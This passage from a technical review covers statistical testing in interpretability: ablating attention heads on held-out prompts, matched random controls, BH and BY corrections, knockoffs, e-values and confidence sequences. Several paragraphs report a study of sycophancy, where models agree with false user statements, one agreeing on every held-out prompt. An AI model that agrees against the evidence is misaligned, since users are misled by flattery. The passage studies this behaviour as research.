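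This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the outside signals, but weaker evidence that restoring them corrects a fault in the score, because 50 attempts give a close pair many chances to swap order. Running the same search on pairs that faithfulness ranked correctly would show how often restoring the signals reverses a correct ranking.

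## Selected heads tested on held-out prompts against matched controls

A held-out effect is hard to judge without knowing how comparable, unselected components score on the same prompts. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) makes this comparison in a small experiment on GPT-2 small. The experiment tests attention heads instead of edges, so its results don't support claims about individual connections. But a test of edges would need the same kind of split and controls, and could go wrong in the same ways.

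### Five heads chosen on half the prompts

Each prompt contains four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should continue with the fourth. Huang generated 200 such prompts and split them into discovery and evaluation halves before measuring any effect. For each of the 144 heads, Huang set the output to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Of the five heads with the largest average fall on the discovery half, three were in layer 0, one was in layer 1 and one was in layer 11.

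On the evaluation half, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The rankings of the 144 heads were almost identical in the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

Huang compared the five heads with 1,000 random sets of five, drawn from all 144 heads, and with 1,000 layer-matched sets. A layer-matched set takes the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set but includes none of the selected heads. The random sets averaged 0.029 nats and the layer-matched sets 0.051. The p-value is

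$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1},$$

where $B$ is the number of control sets and $k$ is the number that do at least as well as the selected one. No control set of either kind did, so both p-values are 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the formula adds one to each count. If the selected set were no different from a random one, $k$ would be equally likely to take any value from 0 to $B$, so the chance of $k$ or fewer is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. The simpler formula $k/B$ can give a p-value of exactly zero, which passes every correction for multiple tests. If a researcher tested each of GPT-2's 9,504 head-to-head edges against 1,000 random draws and no edge had any effect, nine or ten edges on average would get a p-value of zero. With the correct formula, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so BH at 0.05 would select either no edges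 or at least 190. Screening edges this way therefore needs many more draws than testing one group.

### What the controls add

The p-value of 0.001 adds little information beyond the rank correlation. Huang computes a set's effect as the average of its five single-head effects, so a control set can exceed the selected set only if it contains heads with larger effects on the evaluation half. Few such sets can exist, because the two halves rank the heads almost identically. The p-value would be just as low in a model whose top five heads had tiny but consistent effects.

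The effect sizes are better evidence that these heads matter for copying. Judging by the average of the random sets, the five selected heads account for about half of the summed effect of all 144 heads.

Averaging single-head effects avoided further model runs for the controls, but it cannot detect heads that compensate for one another, as some did in the community ablation in GPT-2. All 200 prompts have the same form and use words from the same pool, so the split does not test whether the five heads matter for copying in ordinary text.

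### Whether the effect is specific to copying

Huang also ablated the selected heads on simple additions such as "Q: 7+5=", which had not been used to select the heads. The log-probability of the correct sum fell by 0.273 nats, about two thirds of the fall on copying. The difference between the two falls, 0.139 nats, measures specificity. The table compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a smaller related model on which Huang repeated the whole procedure. The figures in brackets show the range of the middle 90% of control sets.

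| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 72 |
| Rank correlation between halves | 0.974 | 0.957 |
| Copying effect, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Copying effect, random sets | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Copying effect, layer-matched sets | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Specificity, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Specificity, random sets | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |
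| p-value for specificity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In GPT-2, 77 of the 1,000 random sets were at least as specific to copying as the selected heads. Huang then reran the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The selected heads again beat both kinds of control on copying, but their specificity fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the selected heads were clearly more specific than random ones.

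A p-value of 0.274 means the selected heads' specificity is not unusual among GPT-2's heads, but it doesn't show that the specificity is zero. More prompts would settle whether the difference between the tasks is above zero, but they would not remove the variation among the random sets, because heads differ in which tasks they affect.

The arithmetic task is also a weak comparison because GPT-2 never gets the sums right. It gives the correct answer a typical probability of about 0.0006, so a fall of 0.273 nats from that level cannot mean that it lost an ability to add. A control task that GPT-2 can do would be easier to interpret.

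In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found the same gap between importance and specificity in larger models. They used EAP-IG on 1,000 prompts per task to extract circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, then ablated them on 200 held-out prompts. For most tasks, ablating the circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating random components matched in number and type. But on average it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other five tasks' circuits did. The circuits largely consist of the same MLP blocks, with an average overlap of 0.56 between tasks.

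When Li and Subramani used single neurons as nodes, ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another task's. But these neuron-level circuits were much less consistent from prompt to prompt than the coarse circuits. Edges between heads or MLP blocks may, like the coarse circuits, lack task specificity, since an edge into a block that every task uses can pass a held-out test on every task.

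### An error that replicates

Huang first audited existing code that was supposed to ablate one head at a time. GPT-2's attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix, which mixes the heads together. To ablate a head, a researcher has to zero its 64 numbers before this multiplication. The code zeroed 64 numbers after it, which removed part of every head's contribution without fully removing any one head's.

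Suppose a block has two heads that output one number each, 3 and 1, and the matrix turns them into their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Ablating the first head should change the result to 1 and −1. Zeroing the first number after the multiplication instead gives 0 and 2, and that 2 still depends on both heads.

Across the 144 heads, the wrong method's effects had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. Two unrelated rankings would also have no overlap in their top fives 84% of the time, so the wrong method gave essentially no information about which heads mattered. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

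No split of the prompts would catch this mistake, because the code zeroes the same 64 numbers on every prompt and this has a real effect on the output. The wrong ranking would probably replicate on the evaluation half, and its top five heads would probably beat random sets too. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* describes another error of this kind, in which some tokenizers merge neighbouring spaces and silently shift the position at which a researcher measures activations.

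The code should be tested for such errors. Before each experiment, Huang checks that the intervention zeroes all of the requested head's numbers, changes no others, and has no effect once removed. Path patching allows similar checks. Patching an edge with its own clean value should leave the output unchanged. Patching every edge into a receiver, including the one from the token embedding, should give the receiver the same input as the corrupted prompt does.

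### Accuracy and zeros

The choice of metric can also hide an effect on both halves of the data. GPT-2 completes none of the sums correctly, so ablation cannot lower its accuracy on them. It completes 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, but ablation lowers that accuracy only if another word becomes more probable than the right one. Ablating one of the five selected heads lowers the right word's typical probability from about 0.44 to 0.29, which may still leave it the most probable word. Huang used log-probability for this reason.

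Setting a head's output to zero creates a different problem, because later components may receive inputs they never get in normal use, as with the zeros in Geng and colleagues' experiments. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a head's output into its average over a set of reference prompts and its deviation from that average. Zeroing removes both, while replacing the output with the average (mean ablation) removes only the deviation. The paper still uses zeros because mean ablation often failed to separate one group of heads from another, but it interprets a large effect only as a sign that the model needs the heads when their entire output is removed.

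The choice of replacement matters more in some cases than in others. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on maths word problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with zeros and with averages. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found a larger difference when it used single ablations to rank GPT-2's heads and find the backup heads for indirect object identification. The ranking scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with averages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Huang did not repeat the copying experiment with averages, so some of the 0.412 nats may come from the unnatural input.

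### BH on the final tests

*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) applies the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) correction after selecting heads. Floro and Benedetto asked models questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese or a Caucasian American presenter for a talk on feng shui, with "either" as a third option. Binding strength measures how much more a model favours naming a person over answering "either" when one of the two has a cultural link to the subject. They computed it from 847 pairs of prompts about 66 cultural items.

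They looked for heads whose attention patterns distinguish prompts with such a link from prompts without one, and kept two or three per model. They then cut individual edges, a term they use for the attention from one token to another inside a head, not for a connection between two components. Cutting the attention from the linked identity to the item lowered binding strength by 12% to 24% in four instruction-tuned models and by 9% to 17% in their base versions. Cutting the attention from the other identity to the item, in the same heads, raised binding strength by 5% to 6% in the tuned models. The second cut is a good control because it differs from the first only in which identity loses its connection.

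The tests average the 847 pairs within each cultural item, so they do not treat the pairs as independent. The paper then applies BH correction across the eight models, but does not state whether the cuts and their controls form one family of 16 tests or two of eight. All eight cuts of the linked identity remain significant after correction.

This correction accounts for testing eight models but not for searching hundreds of heads in each one. Even if no head had any effect, the strongest of 1,000 heads in each model would typically have a one-sided p-value near 0.0006 on the prompts used to select it, so BH across the eight models would keep all eight heads.

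The risk is smaller in the cultural study because Floro and Benedetto selected heads by their attention patterns, not by measured effects. But they selected and tested the heads on the same distinction, and they acknowledge the circularity. They chose the heads using the tuned models and describe the base models as their test set. This holds out a set of weights but no prompts, and the tuned models started from the base models' weights. Holding out some of the 66 items would be a more direct test.

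The sycophancy study similarly separates the search for heads from the multiple-testing correction. It ranks heads by how much their output changes when a statement is false, keeps those near the top for both sycophancy and factual lying, and intervenes on them as a group. In Llama-3.1-70B, this selects 57 of 5,120 heads. All 18 tests in the BH family are interventions on such groups, so a significant result gives no error rate for individual heads. The family excludes a separate analysis of MLP blocks, which has 32 confidence intervals.

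The correction did not change which tests were significant, since an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would have selected the same 14. Those 14 tests have adjusted p-values of at most 0.023, and the other four have adjusted p-values of at least 0.42. A significant test doesn't establish that the heads play the same role in every model. Activation patching was significant in both 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but it changed the logit difference by −0.74 in one and +3.73 in the other.

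Two of the four failures come from Qwen3-8B, which agreed with the user on every held-out prompt. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* attributes both failures to this ceiling, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because zeroing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages did not change agreement, so the effect evidently depended on the replacement value.

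### Choosing the random controls

Floro and Benedetto also cut the same attention in 100 random sets of heads from the same layers in each tuned model. None of the 400 sets changed binding strength nearly as much as the selected heads did, and the standard deviation of their changes was 1% or less. But the selected heads probably attend from identities to items far more than random heads do, since they were selected for that attention. Cutting a connection that carries little attention changes little, whatever else the head does. Random heads with similar attention to the item would be a fairer comparison.

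In the sycophancy study, the selected heads also write larger outputs than most heads, so the study adds a control group of heads with the same output-matrix norms. The table shows how much the logit difference changes after zeroing each group.

| Model | Selected heads | Norm-matched heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
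| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 |

In Mistral-7B, the selected heads have about 45 times the effect of random heads but only 1.5 times the effect of norm-matched heads, so most of their advantage over random heads could come from the size of their outputs. In Llama-3.3-70B, output size explains very little of the advantage.

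The number of control sets matters as much as the matching. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. They used 12 selection methods, each of which picked 100 heads, about 9% of the total, by how much they attend to a relevant part of an image. In one test, called steering, they forced the selected heads to attend either to the part with the right answer or to a part with a wrong one, and compared the probability of the right answer in the two cases.

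The 12 selected sets had steering scores from −0.30 to 0.17, while single layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. No selected set clearly beat its controls. Kadir and Sonntag point out that two earlier studies of such heads each used only one random set. With a spread this wide, a single random set could make the same heads look far better or far worse than chance.

In their other test, Kadir and Sonntag stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured how much worse the model's answers became. Random sets had almost no effect here, and seven of the 12 selected sets beat all 20 of their controls. But with 20 controls the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is too high to pass a correction for 12 tests. Two of the seven sets were retested with 250 controls, and both passed Holm's correction, a stepwise version of Bonferroni. The other five had only 20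 controls, so they could not have passed however strong their effects were. If each of the seven sets had beaten all of 34 controls, BH at 0.05 would have kept them all.

Controls with almost no effect are also easy to beat, as with the docstring circuit. In a variant of this test with 100 controls per set, two selected sets scored 0.001 and 0.004 out of a possible 0.716. Both beat all their controls, giving a p-value of 0.01, although the model barely depended on either set.

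Kadir and Sonntag also checked whether general attention to images or general damage to the model could explain their strongest results, scores of 0.116 and 0.126 in the original test. The 100 heads that attend most to images in general scored −0.002. Sets chosen to cause general damage, such as all the heads in three adjacent layers, scored at most 0.025. Kadir and Sonntag recommend reporting where a selected set falls among many random sets matched on both layer and attention to the image.

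Even a large, well-matched control group can mislead if the intervention is too strong. The steering setting, which Kadir and Sonntag took from earlier work, in effect forces each head to ignore the rest of the image. In a pilot with much weaker steering, the two sets that scored highest on the masking test reached 0.869 and 0.789, while their controls averaged −0.103 and 0.204. The pilot had only five control sets for each, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/6. Still, it suggests that the random sets varied so much because the steering was extreme, and that the selected heads' failure to stand out at full strength is weak evidence that they are ordinary.

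## Procedures for dependent tests and adaptive searches

The proofs behind BH assume that the tests are independent, or positively dependent in a particular way, and that the researcher fixed the list of tests in advance. A search for edges often breaks both assumptions. To address this, interpretability researchers have recently tried the BY correction, knockoffs (synthetic control features), e-values (a substitute for p-values), and confidence intervals that stay valid however often one looks at them.

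### Why edge tests are dependent

Researchers usually patch every candidate edge on the same prompts. Many edges will have larger effects on the prompts where the model's preference for the right answer is stronger, as the node effects did in the residual-stream experiment.

Edges that share an endpoint are even more closely related. Patching $u \to v$ and patching $u \to w$ insert the same change in $u$'s output, and edges into the same receiver all act through that receiver. Each of GPT-2's 9,504 head-to-head edges shares a head with 262 others. The effects of edges with no common head still combine in the residual stream, where a later component may amplify both effects or compensate for them.

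Correlation between tests can make the number of false positives vary widely from one dataset to another. For example, if 10,000 edges have no average effect but every pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, half the variance of each statistic can be attributed to noise shared by all the edges and half to its own noise. About 56 edges have p-values below 0.05 in a dataset where the shared noise is near zero, compared with about 2,200 where it is two standard deviations from zero.

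### Looking at results before choosing the next test

A researcher who isn't sure about an edge will often run more prompts. Suppose the edge has no effect, and the researcher computes a p-value after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 prompts, stopping as soon as one is below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is then about 14% instead of 5%.

Researchers also let one result determine the next hypothesis. To trace a circuit, they may find a head that affects the answer, test the edges into it, and then test the edges into the strongest senders. If all these tests use the same prompts, chance patterns in those prompts influence both the choice of edges and their p-values. BH and BY also require the total number of edges tested, which researchers don't know when the search starts. A separate evaluation split solves both problems if the search ends before the testing begins, but not if researchers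 alternate between searching and testing.

### The BY correction in two studies

BY keeps its guarantee under any dependence between the tests, but it still needs valid p-values. A census of attention heads in video models illustrates both points. In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that generate short videos using temporal attention heads, which carry information between frames. At up to 60 points during training, the researchers scored how strongly each head concentrated its attention on a few of the 16 frames.

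For each head, they compared a straight trend in this score with one that bends at some point. They computed the p-value from 20,000 simulated heads with a straight trend and correlated noise. They selected a head if it passed BH at 0.05 and its score rose by more than 0.1 over training.

| Model and training run | Heads | BH alone | BH and rise above 0.1 | BY and rise above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
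| 760 million parameters, run A | 448 | 232 | 16 | 12 |
| 760 million parameters, run B | 448 | 226 | 23 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion parameters, run A | 588 | 369 | 75 | 33 |
| 1.03 billion parameters, run B | 588 | 496 | 26 | 20 |

The heads in a run share the order of the training data, the learning-rate schedule and the inputs to each layer, so their tests are dependent. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY) divides the level by 6.7 for 448 heads and by 7.0 for 588, so it is equivalent to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) at about 0.007. BY shortens the lists of selected heads by 23% to 56%.

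Ha and colleagues call their BH level nominal because they have not shown that the p-values are calibrated. They simulate heads as if the checkpoints were evenly spaced, but the real checkpoints are close together early in training and far apart later. Their checks suggest that the test rejects too often. BY can't correct for that, so its lists have no guaranteed false discovery rate either.

The rise filter may preferentially keep false discoveries. The null hypothesis is only that the trend in a head's score has no bend, so a head whose score climbs in a straight line satisfies it, yet that score can easily rise by more than 0.1. BH at 0.05 allows about 12 false discoveries among the 232 heads in the first row.

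Ha and colleagues therefore rely more on repetition across training runs. Five of the heads that BH selected in one 760-million-parameter run were also selected in the other, against 0.8 expected by chance. With BY, the overlap was four against 0.4. All five were in the first temporal block, and within that block the overlap was no greater than chance. So the runs agree on where these heads tend to appear, but not on which heads they are. (This doesn't make the individual heads false, since two training runs may give the same role to different heads.)

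They also ablated ten selected heads while generating 32 videos. A measure of inconsistency between frames was 0.0285 without ablation, 0.0257 after ablating the selected heads and 0.0254 after ablating ten random ones, which gives no sign that the selected heads kept the videos coherent. But the measure is poorly suited to this test because it also falls when a video contains less motion, and both ablations reduced motion. The random heads also came from later layers on average. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the selected heads matter, and correcting the p-values can't resolve this.

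*Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, the study of 80 neurons in a worm, is closer to a screen of edges. Its 6,320 tests per time lag all use scores from one fitted model and windows of activity that overlap in time. For 6,320 tests, BY divides the level by 9.33. Without that division, BH at 0.10 guarantees only that the false discovery rate is at most 0.93 under arbitrary dependence, although only an unusual pattern of dependence would bring the rate near that bound.

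The study compared BH and BY at levels from 0.01 to 0.20 and found BY more conservative, as expected. If each procedure keeps 500 edges at level 0.10, the weakest of them needs a $z$ of about 2.66 under BH and 3.34 under BY. Since $z$ grows with the square root of the amount of data, an edge of a given strength needs about 58% more data to pass under BY than under BH.

BY accounts only for dependence between tests. Successive observations of the same pair of neurons are also correlated, and the study found that standard errors that ignore this would overstate significance by a factor of three. It therefore used a standard error estimate that corrects for this correlation before applying BY. The equivalent correction for patching is to average over token positions within each prompt, as described earlier.

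The Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) procedure divides the false-discovery level by a penalty that grows slowly with the number of tests. The penalty is 9.7 for GPT-2's 9,504 head pairs and 18.4 for the 56.2 million feature pairs in the Geneformer study. Screening first reduces the penalty, for example to 4.5 for a shortlist of 50 edges tested on fresh prompts.

### Knockoffs as negative controls

Matched controls show how a random set of heads behaves under the same intervention. Knockoffs apply a similar idea to each feature separately. For every real feature, the researcher generates, without looking at the outcome, a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features. If a real feature predicts the outcome no better than its copy, the researcher has no reason to select it.

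The copies must meet a strict condition: swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. The researcher then fits one model to the features and copies together and computes, for each feature $j$,

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of the real feature and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ that of its copy. For a feature that adds nothing to the prediction, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are due to chance. The knockoff+ rule selects every feature with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ for which

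$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

If 40 features score at least 0.2 and three score −0.2 or less, the ratio is (3 + 1)/40 = 0.1, so a threshold of 0.2 is acceptable at $q = 0.1$. Because of the added 1, the rule at $q = 0.1$ selects either no features or at least ten. The rule needs no p-values, and the features can depend on each other in any way, provided the copies reproduce that dependence.

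Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the rule to Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Without using the labels, Enkhbayar selected the 512 sparse autoencoder features with the highest average activation out of the 32,768 at one layer. At $q = 0.1$ the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The rule above implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or less.

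The reliability of the 10% figure depends on the copies. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with the features' estimated covariances. But sparse autoencoder features are usually zero and never negative, and one of the three highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of inputs. A normally distributed copy of such a feature is non-zero on every input and negative on many, so swapping the two would clearly change the joint distribution. The guarantee holds for normally distributed data and is at best approximate here. All the results also come from one random draw of the copies, and another draw might produce a somewhat different list.

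The paper concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The selection doesn't support the 75% figure, because a rule that limits false positives can miss many real features. $W$ was positive for 332 features and negative or zero for 180. If uninformative features split evenly between positive and negative, the excess of positive values suggests at least 150 informative features. A feature can also go unselected because another of the 512 carries the same information.

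### From a selected feature to an intervention

The 129 features help predict a label, but Enkhbayar didn't ablate or steer any of them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that such scores generally can't determine what an intervention would do.

Their argument starts from the fact that natural prompts reveal a model's output only for the activations they produce. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and $b$ is zero on every prompt. Models that output $2a$ and $2a + 5b$ then give identical data, so any correlation, test or knockoff statistic has the same value for both. But adding one unit to $b$ leaves the first model's output unchanged and raises the second's by 5. The general theorem covers any intervention whose average edit goes outside the directions in which natural activations vary. Without further restrictions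 on the model, observational data are then compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

This applies to most of the paper's steering experiments, in which nearly all of a typical edit lies outside the observed directions. Such a large share is expected because each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, which can differ in at most ten directions out of several hundred or several thousand. The share would be lower with more prompts.

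Experiments by Guo and colleagues show that the problem also matters in practice. They selected features on 7,063 prompts, using a dependence-aware importance score and BH, and intervened on another 1,755 prompts. They tested four pairs of language models and autoencoders, from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. For each feature, they compared two predictions of an intervention's effect, one from a linear regression of the output on the feature's activation and the other from the model's gradient, as in attribution patching.

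In single-feature ablations, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, while the regression did so in 17% to 35%, which is worse than chance. This may be partly because the regression used only the feature's activation at the last token, so it predicted no change for a feature active only at earlier tokens. In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature barely affected the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

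Features chosen by gradient also had larger ablation effects on the held-out prompts than features chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients. This is partly expected, because the gradient approximates the quantity that ablation measures. The approximation can fail for large changes, as it can when scoring edges.

A knockoff selection with well-made copies is therefore good evidence that most of the selected features carry information about the label. It provides little evidence about whether ablating them would change the answer, by how much, or in which direction. Researchers can still use it as a screen if they then intervene on the selected features using the evaluation split.

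### E-values and e-BH

An e-value is a number $E \ge 0$, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null. An e-value is like the money a gambler has after starting with 1 and betting against the null at fair or unfavourable odds. If the null is true, the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 this way is at most 1 in 20, so an e-value of 20 is at least as strong evidence as a p-value of 0.05.

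The eight patch effects from the opening section show how this works for an edge. Suppose each effect must lie between −1 and 1, and the null hypothesis is that the mean is zero or less. A researcher who decides beforehand to stake 0.9 on every prompt gets

$$E = \prod_{i=1}^{8} (1 + 0.9\,e_i) = 1.27 \times 1.108 \times \dots \times 1.09 \approx 2.7.$$

This is much weaker evidence than the t-test's p-value of 0.007, partly because the bet assumes nothing about the distribution except its range. But the researcher can keep multiplying with new prompts. If the effects stay similar, $E$ will pass 20 after about 25 prompts. The researcher may check $E$ after each prompt and stop at any time.

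For several edges at once, the e-BH procedure sorts the $K$ e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$E_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k},$$

and rejects the null hypotheses for the top $k$ edges. With ten edges and $\alpha = 0.05$, the thresholds are 200, 100, 66.7, 50, 40 and so on.

| Rank | E-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 200 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 66.7 |
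| 4 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 |

The largest passing rank is 3, so e-BH keeps the top three edges, including the one that misses its own threshold.

A short proof shows that e-BH controls the false discovery rate. If e-BH keeps $R$ edges, each has an e-value $E$ of at least $K/(\alpha R)$. Each false edge it keeps adds $1/R$ to the false share, which is therefore an addition of at most $\alpha E/K$. There are at most $K$ null edges, and each has an expected $E$ of at most 1, so summing this bound over them gives an expected false share of at most $\alpha$. The proof does not require the e-values to be independent.

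A researcher who already has p-values can convert them to e-values with $E = \kappa p^{\kappa - 1}$, for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. This loses a lot of power. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the smallest p-value in the earlier ten-edge example, 0.001, becomes an e-value of 15.8, far below 200. E-BH keeps no edges, whereas BH kept five and BY kept one. BY is usually the better choice for one fixed batch of p-values. E-values are more useful when the evidence on each edge arrives in stages.

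### A search for behaviours with controlled errors

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies e-BH to searches run by language models. The hypotheses concern a target model's behaviour, not its internal edges. In one task, an AI agent looks for prompts on which an image generator draws cats of a certain colour disproportionately often. In another, it looks for dishes whose recipes come out longer in French than in English.

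They first tried five existing search methods, such as asking the target model about itself or letting an investigator agent keep a research log. Without statistical tests, between about 40% and 95% of the reported behaviours were false. They then added e-BH. The search uses half of the query budget to propose a list of hypotheses, and the other half is spent on fresh queries that test each one. This matches the division between a discovery split and an evaluation split.

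Their own method, DISCO, doesn't separate the two phases. It queries the target in batches and multiplies each hypothesis's e-values across batches. After each batch, the agent can return to an old hypothesis or propose a new one. A final e-BH step uses the number of hypotheses tested, while ordinary e-BH would need an upper limit fixed beforehand. If the budget allows 100 hypotheses and the agent tests only 20, using the limit would make every threshold five times higher.

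The table gives averages over four text and three image settings at $\alpha = 0.1$. A discovery counts as true if it is significant again on 100 fresh queries. The measured false discovery rate (FDR) comes from a separate estimate based on the same queries.

| Method | Text: FDR | Text: true discoveries | Images: FDR | Images: true discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.67 | 3.63 |
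| Asking the model, with e-BH | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 2.42 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 4.01 | 0.53 | 3.53 |
| Investigator agent, with e-BH | 0.02 | 3.03 | 0.10 | 2.38 |
| Batches, fixed limit on hypotheses | 0.01 | 4.39 | 0.00 | 4.11 |
| DISCO | 0.00 | 7.11 | 0.01 | 6.92 |

Adding e-BH to the five existing searches removed most of the false discoveries, but it also removed an average of 36% of the true ones. In one case the measured false-discovery rate stayed at 0.19, above the target. Madras and colleagues suggest that some hypotheses were too vaguely worded to test properly.

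Some of the lost power was probably avoidable. In the version that splits the budget, every hypothesis gets its own new queries, so once the search is over the tests are independent. Plain BH would have been valid there and would normally keep more discoveries than e-BH. (The study used a boosted form of e-BH, which narrows the gap.)

DISCO found over 60% more true behaviours than the otherwise similar method with a fixed limit. Its measured false discovery rate was far below the permitted 10%, so a less cautious method may be possible. A simpler rule accepts any hypothesis whose e-value passes 10, with no correction for the number of hypotheses. It found 7.86 true behaviours on text and 5.92 on images, with a measured false discovery rate of 0.01 in both, but it exceeded the target rate in simulations where real effects were rare. Real effects are probably rare in a screen of edges too,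 if only effects large enough to matter count as real.

### How the scheme would transfer to edges

For edges, each hypothesis would be that patching a particular edge has an average effect of zero or less, or below some minimum the researcher cares about. A query would be a patched run on a new prompt. The simple version would use half the budget to propose edges, for example by gradient scores or by tracing back from the output, and the other half to patch those edges on new prompts.

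The version with batches would suit circuit tracing, where researchers use each result to choose the next edge. A researcher could patch an edge on ten prompts, drop it if the e-value falls, and return to it later if it looks promising. Suppose the search covers 200 edges and ends with 50 on the list. At $\alpha = 0.05$, each listed edge needs an e-value of at least 80. An edge like the one in the example would reach that after about 36 prompts. If the researcher had to allow for all 9,504 head pairs, the threshold for a list of 50 would be about 3,800, and the same edge would need about 67 prompts.

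Each batch needs new prompts, preferably built from new templates. A patched run on a given prompt always gives the same result, so repeating it adds no evidence about the edge. If a researcher patches one edge, notices something odd on certain prompts and tests a second edge on those same prompts, the second e-value may be biased, and e-BH does not correct for this.

The standard version of DISCO also hides the model's outputs from the searching agent, which learns only the broad range each e-value falls in. Researchers who trace circuits normally look at the effects themselves before choosing the next edge. A variant of DISCO allows this, but its guarantee is weaker, so it would require stricter thresholds.

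### Intervals that allow repeated looks

So far the question has been which effects are real. For a single edge or circuit, a researcher may instead want to know how large the effect is, and to keep adding prompts until the answer is precise enough. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a method for this. The researcher first writes down the quantity to be estimated:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

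$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. For patching, $Y$ can be the share of the clean–corrupted gap that the patch restores, clipped to $[0, 1]$. If the test is of one fixed circuit, $\Pi$ always picks it.

Writing out $\Pi$ matters because the answer can depend heavily on it. Asiaee compared a small image classifier with a pruned version while swapping internal values between images. The two agreed in 99.0% of cases when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

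An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that satisfies

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for all } n) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With probability at least 95% (for $\delta = 0.05$), every interval in the series contains the true value. The researcher can therefore check the interval after each prompt and stop for any reason.

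The simplest construction uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the sample size and the range of the scores, and divides the 5% error among all possible sample sizes. With 2,000 prompts, the interval is the average plus or minus 0.070. If the sample size were fixed at 2,000 in advance, the Hoeffding interval would be plus or minus 0.030, so allowing the analyst to check the results at any time more than doubles the width.

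A betting sequence is much narrower when the scores vary little. For each candidate mean $m$ between 0 and 1, it tracks the product

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big),$$

where the stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier scores. This is the same kind of product as the e-value for an edge. If $m$ is the true mean, there is at most a 5% chance that the product ever reaches 20, so the interval consists of the values of $m$ whose product is still below 20. When the scores are nearly constant, even slightly wrong candidates lose quickly.

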